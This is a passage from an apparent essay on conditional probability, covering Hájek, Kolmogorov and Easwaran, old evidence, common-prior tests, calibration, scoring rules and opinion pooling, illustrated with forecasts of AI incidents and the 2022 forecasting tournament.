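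Such cases are common. Take one proposition for each point on the line. At most two of them can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. We could therefore put all the propositions with an ordinary positive probability in one numbered list, but there are too many points for any such list. The remaining propositions have a probability of zero, no probability, or an infinitesimal one (positive, but smaller than every ordinary positive number). Infinitesimals seem to make the formula work, since an infinitesimal divided by twice itself is 1/2. Hájek objects that nobody can say which infinitesimal is meant, because the proof that suitable ones exist doesn't identify a particular one.

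Another of his examples does not involve infinity. An urn contains 90 red balls and 10 white ones, well mixed. The probability that Joe draws a red ball, given that he draws one ball at random from this urn, is 90%. To get this from the ratio formula, we would need the probability that Joe draws a ball from the urn at all. We can give the answer without that probability, and without knowing who Joe is or whether he has ever been near an urn.

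The example of Joe is more relevant to AI risk forecasts than the example of the random point. An expert may assign a 5% probability to a catastrophe given rapid AI progress, yet have no opinion on how likely rapid progress is. If the ratio formula defined conditional probability, she couldn't assign that 5% without also assigning a probability to rapid progress.

### Objections

Kolmogorov knew about the division by zero and had a more elaborate definition to deal with it. Suppose we pick a random point on the Earth's surface. How probable is it that the point lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator? The answer should be 1/2, but the equator is a line with no area, so its probability is zero. Kolmogorov's refined account starts from an experiment, such as measuring the point's latitude. It gives "west" a probability for each possible result, with one requirement.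 For every set of results B,

∫ P(A|result) dP, taken over B, = P(A & B).

This is the law of total probability for a continuous range of results. A probability of 1/2 at every latitude, including the equator, satisfies it.

The requirement doesn't quite fix the answer. A single latitude adds nothing to an average, so we could set the probability given the equator to 0.9 and still meet the requirement. The answer can also depend on what we measure. Suppose we learn that the point lies on a particular circle through both poles. If we learned this by measuring longitude, the probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/2, because a thin slice between neighbouring meridians is widest there. If we learned it by measuring the point's distance from the circle, the probability is 1/3, because a thin strip around the circle has the same width everywhere.

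In *Conditional Probabilities*, Kenny Easwaran discusses the choice between the refined account and the primitive one. He has defended the refined account. He points out that when we update on evidence, test a hypothesis or choose an action, the condition is always one of a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. This makes dependence on an experiment look less strange. He also rejects some of Hájek's examples because the probabilities in them have no use. For instance, once we know a coin came up heads, nobody needs a probability given that it came up tails.

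Hájek replies that the refined account still has the unconditional P(A & B) on its right-hand side. This is harmless for the random point, but Joe's draw has no unconditional probability. Easwaran considers most of Hájek's examples inconclusive and concentrates on conditions with probability zero, so a good deal depends on whether Joe's case is a valid counterexample.

We can't give Joe's draw a probability of 1/2 just because he either draws a ball or doesn't. By the same reasoning, we would give 1/2 to his drawing one while whistling "Waltzing Matilda" and 1/2 to his drawing one while singing "The Star-Spangled Banner". He can't whistle and sing at once, so these add up to more than the 1/2 we gave to his drawing a ball at all. A better objection to Hájek is that we can know a ratio without knowing its terms. Two children who balance on a seesaw weigh the same, even if we have no idea how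 much. Hájek replies that the children do have weights, whereas we may have no credence about Joe. This seems right for people who have never thought about Joe, and equally right for the expert with no opinion on the speed of AI progress.

Another objection accepts Hájek's third premise but argues that if P(A) equals the probability of A given a tautology, then unconditional probabilities exist. Easwaran compares them to theorems in logic, which we can describe either as sentences that follow from a tautology or as sentences that follow from no premises. Whether we call the condition empty or absent seems to be a matter of terminology. It is still disputed whether these probabilities are enough to determine all the others, and Joe suggests that they aren't.

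Whether such a number exists hardly matters for forecasting. The probability of A given only a tautology is the probability of a $100 million AI incident given no information, not even that computers exist. Neither Ben's 5% nor any published forecast is that probability.

Makinson doubts that the background belongs in the mathematics. A two-place probability function still depends on the range of possibilities over which we define it. If we add that range as a third place, the new function depends on a range too, and so on without end. He compares probability to the word "everyone". "Everyone has arrived" is about the guests rather than all of humanity, but logicians don't put the guest list into the formula. They specify it when they apply the formula to a party. This is a good reason not to change the textbook mathematics, but forecasters still need to state their background information,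 because they are applying the theory when they publish a forecast.

The strongest objection to the argument from John Smith comes from radical subjectivists, who require only that credences be coherent. On their view, Ben's 5% credence in A is a fact about Ben and needs no reference class. Hájek agrees that this avoids the reference class problem, but objects that the theory gives us no reason to listen to Ben, since a credence of 95% would be just as coherent. If Ben defends his 5% by pointing to past incidents, he has to decide which incidents to count, which is the same reference class problem that John Smith's case raises.

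The same dispute has come up in medicine. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should understand probabilities as credences about the individual patient, to avoid some important problems. Devanesan replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) that Fuller has misidentified the issue and so hasn't solved it. A doctor still has to base a credence about one patient on something, usually how other patients fared.

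### Three meanings of "relative to K"

The statement "5%, given K" can mean three things, and the thesis has different consequences for each.

Mathematically, K is just a proposition that we enter into the probability function alongside A. It can be evidence or a supposition, such as "AGI exists by 2100". But many functions obey the probability axioms, so a statement about the probability of A given K is definite only once we know which function is meant.

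K can also be what a particular person knows, in which case 5% is that person's credence. Easwaran points out that P(A|K) is then an incomplete description, because two people with the same knowledge may have different credences. The notation also has to identify the person, as in P_Ben(A|K). De Finetti's "state of information" can go after the bar because it is a proposition, but the person's psychology can't. Since Ben is already certain of K, his credence in A given K is the same as his credence in A, so adding "given K" tells us something about Ben without changing the number.

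Easwaran finds a similar mismatch in statistics. Suppose an urn contains 3 white balls and 7 black ones, and we draw two without putting the first one back. The probability that the second ball is black is 7/10, and given that the first was white it is 7/9. The condition that the first ball was white has its own probability, but for a frequentist the contents of the urn do not. They are a fixed background that must be in place before there are any probabilities, so they don't belong after the bar in a conditional probability. Of the interpretations Easwaran examines, only actual frequency makes every probability conditional on something substantial, because a frequency is always a frequency within some group.

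Finally, K can be evidence that supports A to a particular degree. This is Keynes's reading, and Climenhaga defends a version of it. Support, like entailment, holds between propositions regardless of what anyone thinks, so Ben can misjudge how strongly his evidence supports A.

| What K is | What "5%, given K" claims | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| An argument of a function | A specified function returns 5% for A and K | A mistake in the calculation |
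| What Ben knows | Ben knows K and has a credence of 5% in A | Ben actually has some other credence |
| Evidence for A | K supports A to degree 5% | K supports A more strongly or more weakly |

Suppose a colleague of Ben's also knows K and nothing else, and gives A 8%. Both statements are true if the numbers are credences, but at most one is true if they are degrees of support and K supports A to exactly one degree. Climenhaga leaves open whether it does, since support could be imprecise, or several degrees could be equally legitimate.

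If K supports A to a certain degree, then someone whose evidence is K should believe A to that degree. Nelson (2009), in *On background*, similarly proposes that our credence in A should equal the objective probability of A given the background information available to us. He treats objective probability, like support, as a function with two places.

One can believe in degrees of support without treating conditional probability as primitive. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, for example, accepts that support is mind-independent but defines conditional probability with the ratio formula, starting from how plausible each hypothesis is before any investigation.

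### Evidence the forecaster already had

Climenhaga's main argument for degrees of support comes from the problem of old evidence, which goes back to a 1980 book by Clark Glymour. Once we have learned a fact, our credence in it is 100%. The fact then seems unable to support any theory we think of later, because no theory can make it more probable.

In Climenhaga's example, a man draws a white ball from an urn that contains three balls, each either black or white, and puts it back. Only afterwards does he learn that a coin toss decided which urn he would get. Urn 1 has two black balls and one white, and urn 2 has one black and two white. How probable is it that he has urn 1? He uses Bayes' rule:

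P(urn 1|white) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3.

This calculation is right, and the 1/3 in it, the probability of a white ball given urn 1, makes sense as a degree of support. "The urn has one white ball in three" supports "the ball is white" to degree 1/3, whatever anyone has seen and in whatever order. The 1/3 isn't his current credence, because he saw the ball before he heard about the two urns, so he is certain that it was white whichever urn he has. Using 100% for both urns would give 1/2, which is wrong. The 1/3 isn't an earlier credence of his either, because he had never considered these urns before the draw.

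Someone who prefers credences can reply that 1/3 is the credence the man *would* have had if he had thought about the urns before the draw. Climenhaga changes the story to block this reply. The white ball is now the first thing the man ever learns, before he has any credences, and the probability is still 1/3. Someone who prefers credences could then appeal to what an ideal reasoner with no evidence would believe. But we work that out by counting the balls in the urn, without thinking about the reasoner, so it is hard to see what the reasoner adds.

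James Hawthorne argued in 2005 that Bayesians need both degrees of belief and degrees of support, and forecasters have practical reasons to agree. Suppose Ben has known for months that an AI agent broke into a government website. He now hears a new theory that a flaw in widely used agent software makes such break-ins more likely. The rest of what he knows supports the theory to degree 20%, and a break-in by now was 60% likely if the theory is true and 20% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds on the theory rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. If Ben instead used his present credence in the break-in, he would set both likelihoods to 100% and stay at 20%. He would be ignoring his best evidence for the theory only because he learned of the break-in before he heard the theory.

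Climenhaga's urn example shows that we sometimes reason about support, but not that a messy public record supports a forecast to a degree of exactly 5%. We know the degrees in his example because we know what is in the urns, and nobody has a comparable count for AI test reports. Frank Ramsey made a related complaint about Keynes in 1926, saying that he could not discern any relation of partial support between simple propositions such as "a is red" and "b is red". Climenhaga replies that such relations may exist without being logical in Ramsey's sense. That seems fair, but forecasters still lack a method for estimating them.

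### Ben's 5% and Ana's 30%

If every probability is conditional, Ben's 5% is a value of P(A|K) and Ana's 30% is a value of P(A|K & E), so they don't contradict each other. Ben would be mistaken if he told Ana, "No, it's 5%," and so would a newspaper that printed the two numbers as rival estimates of the risk.

Ana and Ben could still disagree about what Ana's report means, which depends on Ben's own P(A|K & E). Even if they agree, labelling each number with its background information doesn't guarantee that one coherent probability function could produce them all.

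The thesis also doesn't specify which background to use. P(A|K), P(A|K & E) and P(A|K & E & F) are all valid probabilities, and so is the probability of A given only the reassuring half of the public record. The usual advice to use all the evidence one has doesn't follow from the thesis. Hájek concedes that the practical problem remains, because an insurer who knows John Smith's chances relative to every class he belongs to still has to pick one of those chances to set his premium. Similarly, an AI company could publish an accurate probability of an incident and state the background correctly, but leave its own unpublished test reports out of that background.

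## When different forecasts can both be right

Ben's forecast is 5%, given K, and Ana's is 30%, given K and E. Whether one probability function could produce both depends on how probable a report like Ana's was, given only what Ben knows. Neither of them has stated that probability.

### A test for two forecasts

By the multiplication axiom, the probability of the report and the incident together is P(E|K) × P(A|K & E). This can't exceed the probability of the incident, which is Ben's P(A|K). Dividing by Ana's forecast gives

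P(E|K) ≤ P(A|K) / P(A|K & E) = 0.05 / 0.30 = 1/6.

If Ben thinks a report this alarming was 25% likely, his 5% and Ana's 30% can't come from a common prior. A common prior is a single probability function that gives both forecasts once we add each person's evidence. Under a common prior, the cases with such a report would alone make the incident 25% × 30% = 7.5% likely, which is more than Ben's 5%.

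If he thinks it was 10% likely, the numbers fit, and the law of total probability also fixes the risk when there is no such report:

0.05 = 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × P(A|K & not E).

The unknown term is 0.02 / 0.90, or about 2.2%. Ben is therefore committed to cutting his forecast by more than half if he learns that there is no report like Ana's, though he may not have noticed this.

| Probability of such a report, given K | Risk if there is no such report |
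|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 6 | 0% |
| 25% | Impossible (it would have to be negative) |

Reassuring reports can be much more common. If Ana's report had lowered her forecast to 1%, the same argument, applied to the incident not happening, would allow P(E|K) to be as high as 95/99, or about 96%. Ben can therefore expect good news nearly every time, but he should already be worried if he expects bad news half the time.

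The test is informative only if E means "a report at least this alarming" and not the exact document. Nobody would have given Ana's report, word for word, a probability of even one in a million beforehand, and almost any two forecasts pass when E is that narrow. Any two forecasts strictly between 0% and 100% fit some common prior. For example, forecasts of 5% and 99% are compatible if the evidence behind the 99% had a prior probability of no more than about 5%. "We have different information" can therefore explain almost any disagreement, and the explanation is testable only when somebody says how likely that information was beforehand.

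We can also ask how often large gaps should occur. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, consider two experts with the same "worldview", by which they mean that each would reach the other's conclusions if they knew exactly what the other knows. Let δ be a number below 1/2. The probability that the two forecasts end up at least 1 − δ apart is then at most

2δ / (1 + δ).

For a gap of at least 90 percentage points, δ is 0.1 and the limit on the probability of such a gap is about 18%. *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) shows that the limit is δ, or 10%, if one expert knows everything the other knows. Gaps of 50 points or less have no such limit. If one person knows only that a coin is fair and another has seen how it landed, their probabilities of heads are always 50 points apart.

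The limits are tighter for improbable events. Burdzy and Pitman show that if the shared prior is p, the average gap is at most 2p(1 − p). Two people who start from 5% and receive different evidence will therefore be at most 9.5 points apart on average. A single gap of 25 points, like Ana and Ben's, is no reason to doubt that they share a prior, but repeated gaps of that size on questions of this kind would be.

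### Many forecasts at once

With more forecasts, we need a more general test, and we can use de Finetti's idea of coherence. A set of forecasts is coherent if at least one joint distribution agrees with all of them. A, E and F can each be true or false, so there are eight possible cases. A joint distribution gives each case a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1.

Every forecast then becomes a linear equation. In Ben's, the weights of the four cases with A add up to 0.05. In Ana's, the total weight of the cases with both A and E is 0.3 times the total weight of all the cases with E. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, either finds suitable weights or proves that there are none. The number of cases doubles with every new proposition, so thirty propositions produce about a billion cases.

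Here is a set that fails, with K in the background throughout:

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| The incident happens (A) | 5% |
| A report like Ana's exists (E) | 10% |
| A, if E | 30% |
| A report like Chen's exists (F) | 40% |
| A, if F | 10% |
| Both reports exist | 1% |

Both reports pass the simple test, since 10% is below 1/6 and 40% is below 1/2. But the incident has a 3% chance of happening along with a report like Ana's, and a 4% chance with one like Chen's. The overlap between these cases is at most 1%, so the incident must have a probability of at least 3% + 4% − 1% = 6%. If we drop any one of the six numbers, the other five are consistent.

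A bookmaker could exploit this set using tickets that pay $100 if a stated event happens. She buys a ticket on A for $5 and one on "both reports" for $1. She sells a ticket on "A and E" for $3 and one on "A and F" for $4. She has taken in $1 more than she spent, and she keeps at least that much whatever happens, because the tickets she bought always pay at least as much as the ones she sold. If A happens and both reports exist, for example, she collects $200 and pays out $200.

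If one person offers all six prices, that person is incoherent. If several people offer them, the sure loss shows only that the six numbers can't all come from the same probability function. It doesn't show which number is wrong. Each person may still be coherent, and none of them individually faces a sure loss, because the loss is certain only for the group as a whole.

A group can face a sure loss even when its members' forecasts can come from a common prior. The bookmaker can buy a ticket on A from Ben for $5 and sell it to Ana for $30, a certain profit of $25. To test for a common prior, she has to commit to her trades before anyone knows whether the report exists. Suppose she promises to buy from Ben at $5 and sell to Ana at whatever Ana later thinks the ticket is worth. She makes $25 in the 10% of cases with a report and loses about $2.78 in the other 90%, which averages out to zero.

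*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) gives a test, for any number of people, of whether a pattern of forecasts can come from a common prior. The pattern is how often each combination of forecasts occurs. In the test, an imaginary mediator trades with each person at a price equal to that person's forecast. The pattern passes exactly when no such trading scheme guarantees the mediator a profit on average.

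Two people with a common prior can both be right given what they know, even if neither forecast helps predict the other. Suppose someone draws two numbers at random between 0 and 100, and an event happens if they add up to more than 100. Each person sees one number. Whoever sees 70 should forecast 70%, because the other number is above 30 in 70% of cases. In other situations, two people whose forecasts are always either 1/3 or 2/3 can be on opposite sides two-thirds of the time, though Robert Aumann's agreement theorem rules out their *always* being on opposite sides.

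We can't add a third person whose forecast is also spread evenly from 0% to 100% and independent of the others, because the three forecasts together fail the test even though each pair passes. Suppose the mediator sells a $100 ticket to anyone above 2/3 and buys one from anyone below 1/3, always at a price that person considers fair. On average she takes in about $66.70 more than she pays. When she sells more tickets than she buys, she has to cover the difference herself, which costs her at most about $55.60 on average. She can expect to make at least $11 overall. That can't happen if the three people share a prior, so checking a panel's forecasts two at a time isn't enough.

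### Backgrounds that are contradictory, tacit or impossible

Burdzy and Pitman prove that the gap between the probabilities of an event under two conditions is limited by how much the conditions overlap. If both hold in half of the cases where at least one does, the two probabilities can differ by at most 50 percentage points. If the conditions exclude each other, there is no limit. One forecaster can give 1% on the supposition that AI progress is slow, another can give 99% on the supposition that it is rapid, and a single probability function can include both. The two forecasts can conflict only when combined with a further probability. For instance, if progress must be either slow or rapid, an overall forecast below 1% or above 99% would be inconsistent with them.

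The situation is different when forecasters treat contradictory claims as evidence. One Australian official may still have been relying on OpenAI's first email about the Medicare intrusion when another had already read the company's later correction about credentials. Their forecasts of further damage could both follow from the same prior. But the first official's forecast would rest on a false belief, and the shared prior wouldn't make it any safer to act on.

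Other background information is too extensive or too tacit to write down. An engineer who has spent ten years testing AI agents can't list everything behind her 30% forecast. A partial solution is to use the forecast itself in place of the information behind it. If someone's forecast is the probability of A given all their information, it is also the probability of A given only that they arrived at that forecast. Ben can therefore replace E with "someone with Ana's access ends up at 30% or more" and ask how likely he thought that was. If he shares a prior with her, his answer must again be at most one in six.

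This doesn't tell us whether they share a prior. Burdzy and Pal's definition of a common worldview depends on what each expert would conclude with all the other's knowledge, and nobody can fully convey ten years of experience in writing. If Ben reads everything Ana can write down and stops at 8%, their remaining disagreement could be because he lacks her experience or because she gives it too much weight. More conditional forecasts would help. Ben and Ana could each say how likely various test results are and what they would infer from each one. We could then check whether their numbers are compatible without a full list of what either of them knows.

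The test also fails when a forecaster assigns a condition zero probability. If Ben is certain that no report like Ana's could exist, then P(E|K) = 0, and the inequality holds whatever Ana's forecast is. His overall forecast does not limit what he should think if the report does appear.

If conditional probability is primitive, Ben can still have a forecast for that case, but even a long list of such forecasts may leave gaps. Wheeler and Cozman, in *On the Imprecision of Full Conditional Probabilities*, describe coins whose edges are part amber and part blue, and which have probability zero of landing on the edge. We toss one coin and then a second, whose edge is two-thirds blue if the first landed heads and one-third blue if it landed tails. For each coin, we also know the probabilities of amber and blue given that it lands on its edge.

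Suppose that exactly one of the two coins landed on its edge. Wheeler and Cozman show that any probability from 0 to 2/3 that the first landed heads and the second landed on blue is then consistent with what we know. The probability is 0 if the first coin is infinitely more likely to land on its edge than the second. It is 2/3 if the first landing heads and the second landing on its edge is infinitely more probable than any other way for exactly one coin to land on its edge. The usual description of the coins gives all these events a probability of zero, so it doesn't rank them. A forecaster who rules out both AGI and a successful ban on it has the same problem if we ask what happens given that one of them occurs. In practice it is much easier to give unlikely conditions small positive probabilities and compare those.

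### Calibrated forecasters who disagree

So far, we have called two forecasts "right" together if one probability function could produce both. But a probability function can be coherent and still bear no relation to the world. We could instead ask whether forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

Suppose Ben forecasts the chance of an incident in 1,000 situations, knowing the equivalent of K in each. In 100 of them there is an alarming report, and 30 of those lead to an incident. Of the other 900, 20 lead to an incident. Ben never sees the reports and says 5% every time. He is calibrated, because 50 of the 1,000 situations lead to an incident. A second forecaster, Dina, always learns whether there is a report. She says 30% when there is one and 2.2% when there isn't, so she is calibrated too, even though her forecast never matches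 Ben's.

A scoring rule can still separate them. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. It is a "proper" rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their actual credence. Ben's expected score is

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.

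Someone who gives a calibrated forecast of x has an expected score of x(1 − x), so Dina's average is

0.10 × (0.30 × 0.70) + 0.90 × (0.022 × 0.978) ≈ 0.0406.

A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) minus the variance of their forecasts, where p is how often the event happens overall. Ben's forecasts have no variance and Dina's have a variance of about 0.007, so her expected score is better by that amount. Calibration alone is a low standard, because anyone who knows the overall frequency can meet it by forecasting that number every time.

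A single event can easily favour the person who knows less. When there is a report, no incident follows 70% of the time. Dina then scores worse than Ben (0.09 against 0.0025), although she had better evidence and used it correctly. With these numbers, it would take about 470 independent events for her expected advantage to be twice the typical random error in the average. There won't be 470 comparable $100 million AI incidents to score for a long time, if ever.

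Scoring rules give a second argument for coherence, because an incoherent forecaster can improve their score without learning anything about the world. De Finetti made one argument from bets and another from a quadratic score like Brier's, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, note that the two lead to the same standard. Take the person from earlier with a credence of 75% in a claim and 30% in its negation. Their two Brier scores add up to 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Lowering both credences by 2.5 points makes them add up to 100% and improves the total score by 0.00125 in either case. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a theorem that connects coherence to this kind of result for proper scoring rules in general.

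### Can a relative forecast be wrong?

Even if Ben states his forecasts in the form "5%, given K", his record can show that they are poor. When the incident happens, he can fairly reply that he didn't have Ana's report, because a 5% forecast allows for one such incident. But that reply doesn't excuse him if a fifth of the events to which he gives 5% happen. He is then overconfident relative to his own background information, which is all he claimed to be using.

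Ben can't blame the evidence he was missing, either. Before someone learns new evidence, the average of the forecasts it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, must equal their present forecast. Arieli and colleagues call this the martingale condition. For example, a 5% forecast might have a 10% chance of rising to 30% and a 90% chance of falling to 2.2%, which gives an average of about 5%. Missing evidence therefore shouldn't make Ben's forecasts too high or too low on average. If he keeps raising his forecast after new reports, he should have started with a higher one.

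Ben may be the least likely to accept this. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proves that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, and he regards the result as destructive for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often badly calibrated, but the theory requires them to expect otherwise, so they can't use it to identify when to distrust their own probabilities. Checking Ben's calibration requires comparing his forecasts with what happened.

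The check works only for events that happen often enough to leave a record, or for forecasts we are willing to score as a group. An extinction forecast has no record of its own. Ben could also be wrong about how strongly K supports A, if degrees of support exist, but we would learn very little about that from a single outcome.

Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. A forecast of "5% if AI progress is rapid" can be scored only if progress turns out to be rapid. When a forecaster gives one number for slow progress and another for rapid progress, at most one of them can be scored.

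This weakens the incentive to think carefully about scenarios that seem remote. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk under rapid progress is 5% but carelessly writes down 50%. If the forecast is scored, the mistake worsens the expected Brier score by 0.45², or about 0.2. But if the forecaster thinks rapid progress is only 2% likely, the expected penalty is about 0.004. Sceptics may therefore be penalised least for poor answers about the scenarios that matter most for catastrophic risk.

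### How the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts fared

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI extinction a median probability of 0.38% also asked about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, examines 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released.

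Both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

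| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Different background information explains part of this. Nobody in October 2022 knew how good the next generation of language models would be, so a low probability for what later happened isn't by itself a mistake. But both groups had the same cut-off date, so it can't explain why the experts gave these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

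The four results aren't independent, because improvements in language models drove all of them. Someone who had underestimated those models would have been wrong on all four questions for the same reason. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, therefore overstates the evidence. The evidence still favours the experts, but the combined ratio may be much closer to that of a single question.

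The experts' advantage didn't extend to the whole set of questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the subject experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture from the air than the 0.01 million tonnes achieved that year. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference.

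Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters can do well on such questions by expecting nothing new, which prepares them poorly for judging an unprecedented risk.

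The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, as they had hoped to. One question that resolves in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

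## Combining forecasts that rest on different evidence

Someone who has heard Ana's 30% and Chen's 10% would like to know how likely the incident is given both of their reports, P(A|K & E & F). The two forecasts don't determine this probability, and the usual ways of averaging them can give a very different one.

### Two forecasts don't determine a third

Suppose each of two reports makes the incident 10% likely for someone who has read only that report. Here is one way this could come about in 1,000 situations with the same public record:

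| Which reports exist | Situations | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first | 90 | 0 |
| Only the second | 90 | 0 |
| Neither | 810 | 0 |

Suppose one report shows that an AI agent has learned an administrator's password, and another shows that the company has switched off its second login check. Either problem is harmless without the other. Each report exists in 100 situations, 10 of which lead to an incident, but an incident always follows when both reports exist.

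We could also put ten incidents in each of the two middle rows and none in the top row. The incident would still be 10% likely given either report alone, but its probability given both would be zero. So a person who hears "10%" twice can't calculate the probability given both reports without knowing how the two pieces of evidence are related.

### Merging independent evidence

The calculation is easy if the reports are independent given A and also independent given not-A. This means that if we already knew whether the incident was going to happen, learning that one report exists would tell us nothing about the other. The likelihood ratios of the two reports then multiply. Ana's likelihood ratio is her odds divided by the odds she started from, and Chen's is the same for him, so if they started from the same prior,

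combined odds = Ana's odds × Chen's odds / shared prior odds.

Ana's odds are 3 to 7 and Chen's are 1 to 9. If their shared prior is Ben's 5%, the prior odds are 1 to 19, and the combined odds are

(3/7 × 1/9) / (1/19) = 19/21,

which is a probability of 47.5%. This is higher than either forecast. Chen's 10% looks reassuring next to Ana's 30%, but he started at 5%, so his report was bad news as well. It doubled his odds, and hers multiplied her odds by about eight.

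The result depends heavily on the prior:

| Shared prior | Ana's 30% and Chen's 10% combined |
|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 4.5% |

If Chen's prior was 10%, his report didn't change his estimate of the risk, so Ana's forecast should stay the same. If his prior was 20%, the report lowered his estimate, so Ana should lower her forecast too.

With more than two people, we divide by the prior odds once for every person after the first. Otherwise the public record, which they all used, would count several times. If ten people have read only the public record and all say 5%, the formula returns 5%. Multiplying their odds without dividing would give about one in six trillion. *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011) makes the same correction in physics, where plain multiplication works only if the shared prior is uniform.

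Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call rules of this kind multiplicative pooling. They prove that only these rules give the same result whether one person learns something privately before the group combines its forecasts or the whole group learns it afterwards. They also point out that people with separate evidence shouldn't always adopt a forecast they agree on. If each member of a climate panel has private evidence that raised their probability from a low prior to 90%, the panel's forecast should be above 90%. Similarly, if Ana and Chen had both gone from 5% to 10%, their combined forecast would be 19%.

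All this assumes that we know each person's starting forecast. Suppose Ana was already at 25% before she read her report. In that case, the report multiplied her odds by only 1.3, and Ben, who starts at 5%, should end up at 12.5% after taking both reports into account. Her final forecast is 30% in both cases, so Ben has to ask her for her earlier forecast too.

### Overlapping evidence and shared false alarms

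Ana's and Chen's reports might both draw on the same leaked test. Suppose the leak alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would take Ben from 5% to 7.3%. Both Ana's and Chen's odds already include the leak, so the formula would count it twice. Dividing instead by the odds given everything the two reports have in common, including the leak, corrects this. If the rest of their evidence is independent, the combined forecast is 38% instead of 47.5%. If Ana's report contains everything in Chen's, the combined forecast is her 30%.

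Reports can also be related without sharing any content. For example, two laboratories might use the same faulty test software and so raise false alarms together. Suppose, as before, that a report like Ana's had a 10% probability given K and one like Chen's had 40%. These numbers imply that a report like Chen's exists in 80% of the cases where the incident is coming. Now suppose that every false alarm like Ana's comes with a report like Chen's, but that the two are still independent when the incident is coming. Chen's report is then more common when Ana's is a false alarm (100%) than when it is right (80%), so it is weak evidence against the incident. The combined forecast is about 26%, which is lower than Ana's.

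If the two laboratories never raise a false alarm together, the incident is certain given both reports. Depending on how the reports are related, these forecasts and frequencies are compatible with any combined forecast from 22% to 100%. The 47.5% therefore depends on assuming independence, which may well be false for two teams that test similar AI agents with similar methods.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

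In practice, people who combine forecasts usually don't have the evidence behind them and use a pooling formula instead. Linear pooling is a weighted average of the probabilities:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + …, with weights that add up to 1.

With equal weights, the average of Ana's 30% and Chen's 10% is 20%. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, raises each person's probability for an outcome to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and then rescales them so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds. For Ana and Chen, that is √(3/7 × 1/9), or about 0.22, which is a probability of about 18%.

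Neither result can fall outside the range of the forecasts, so neither formula can reach 47.5%. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when people have the same information but interpret it differently, and multiplicative pooling when each person has private information. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as a way to account for the evidence behind those opinions.

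Linear pooling, unlike logarithmic pooling, can give different results depending on whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose the government makes an announcement that is 80% likely if the incident is coming and 20% likely if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. If we average Ana's and Chen's forecasts first, the group's 20% rises to 50%. If they update first, they go to 63% and 31%, which average to 47%. An official could move the group's forecast by three points by choosing when to make the announcement. Logarithmic pooling gives 47% in either order. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The merging formula has it too, as long as we update the shared prior in the denominator as well.

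In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew explain that linearly pooling two people's forecasts and then updating on new evidence usually gives a different result from updating first and then pooling. The results match only if one person has all the weight, the two agree about how likely the evidence was, or they agree about the probability of the event given that evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew don't consider this a devastating objection to linear pooling, because the weights should arguably change when evidence comes in. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horses, but Daniel was much more confident than Fang that a horse, Sugar, had won yesterday. When they learn that she did win, Daniel should get more weight. If we multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to the evidence, then rescale the weights to sum to 1, pooling after the update gives the same result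 as pooling before it.

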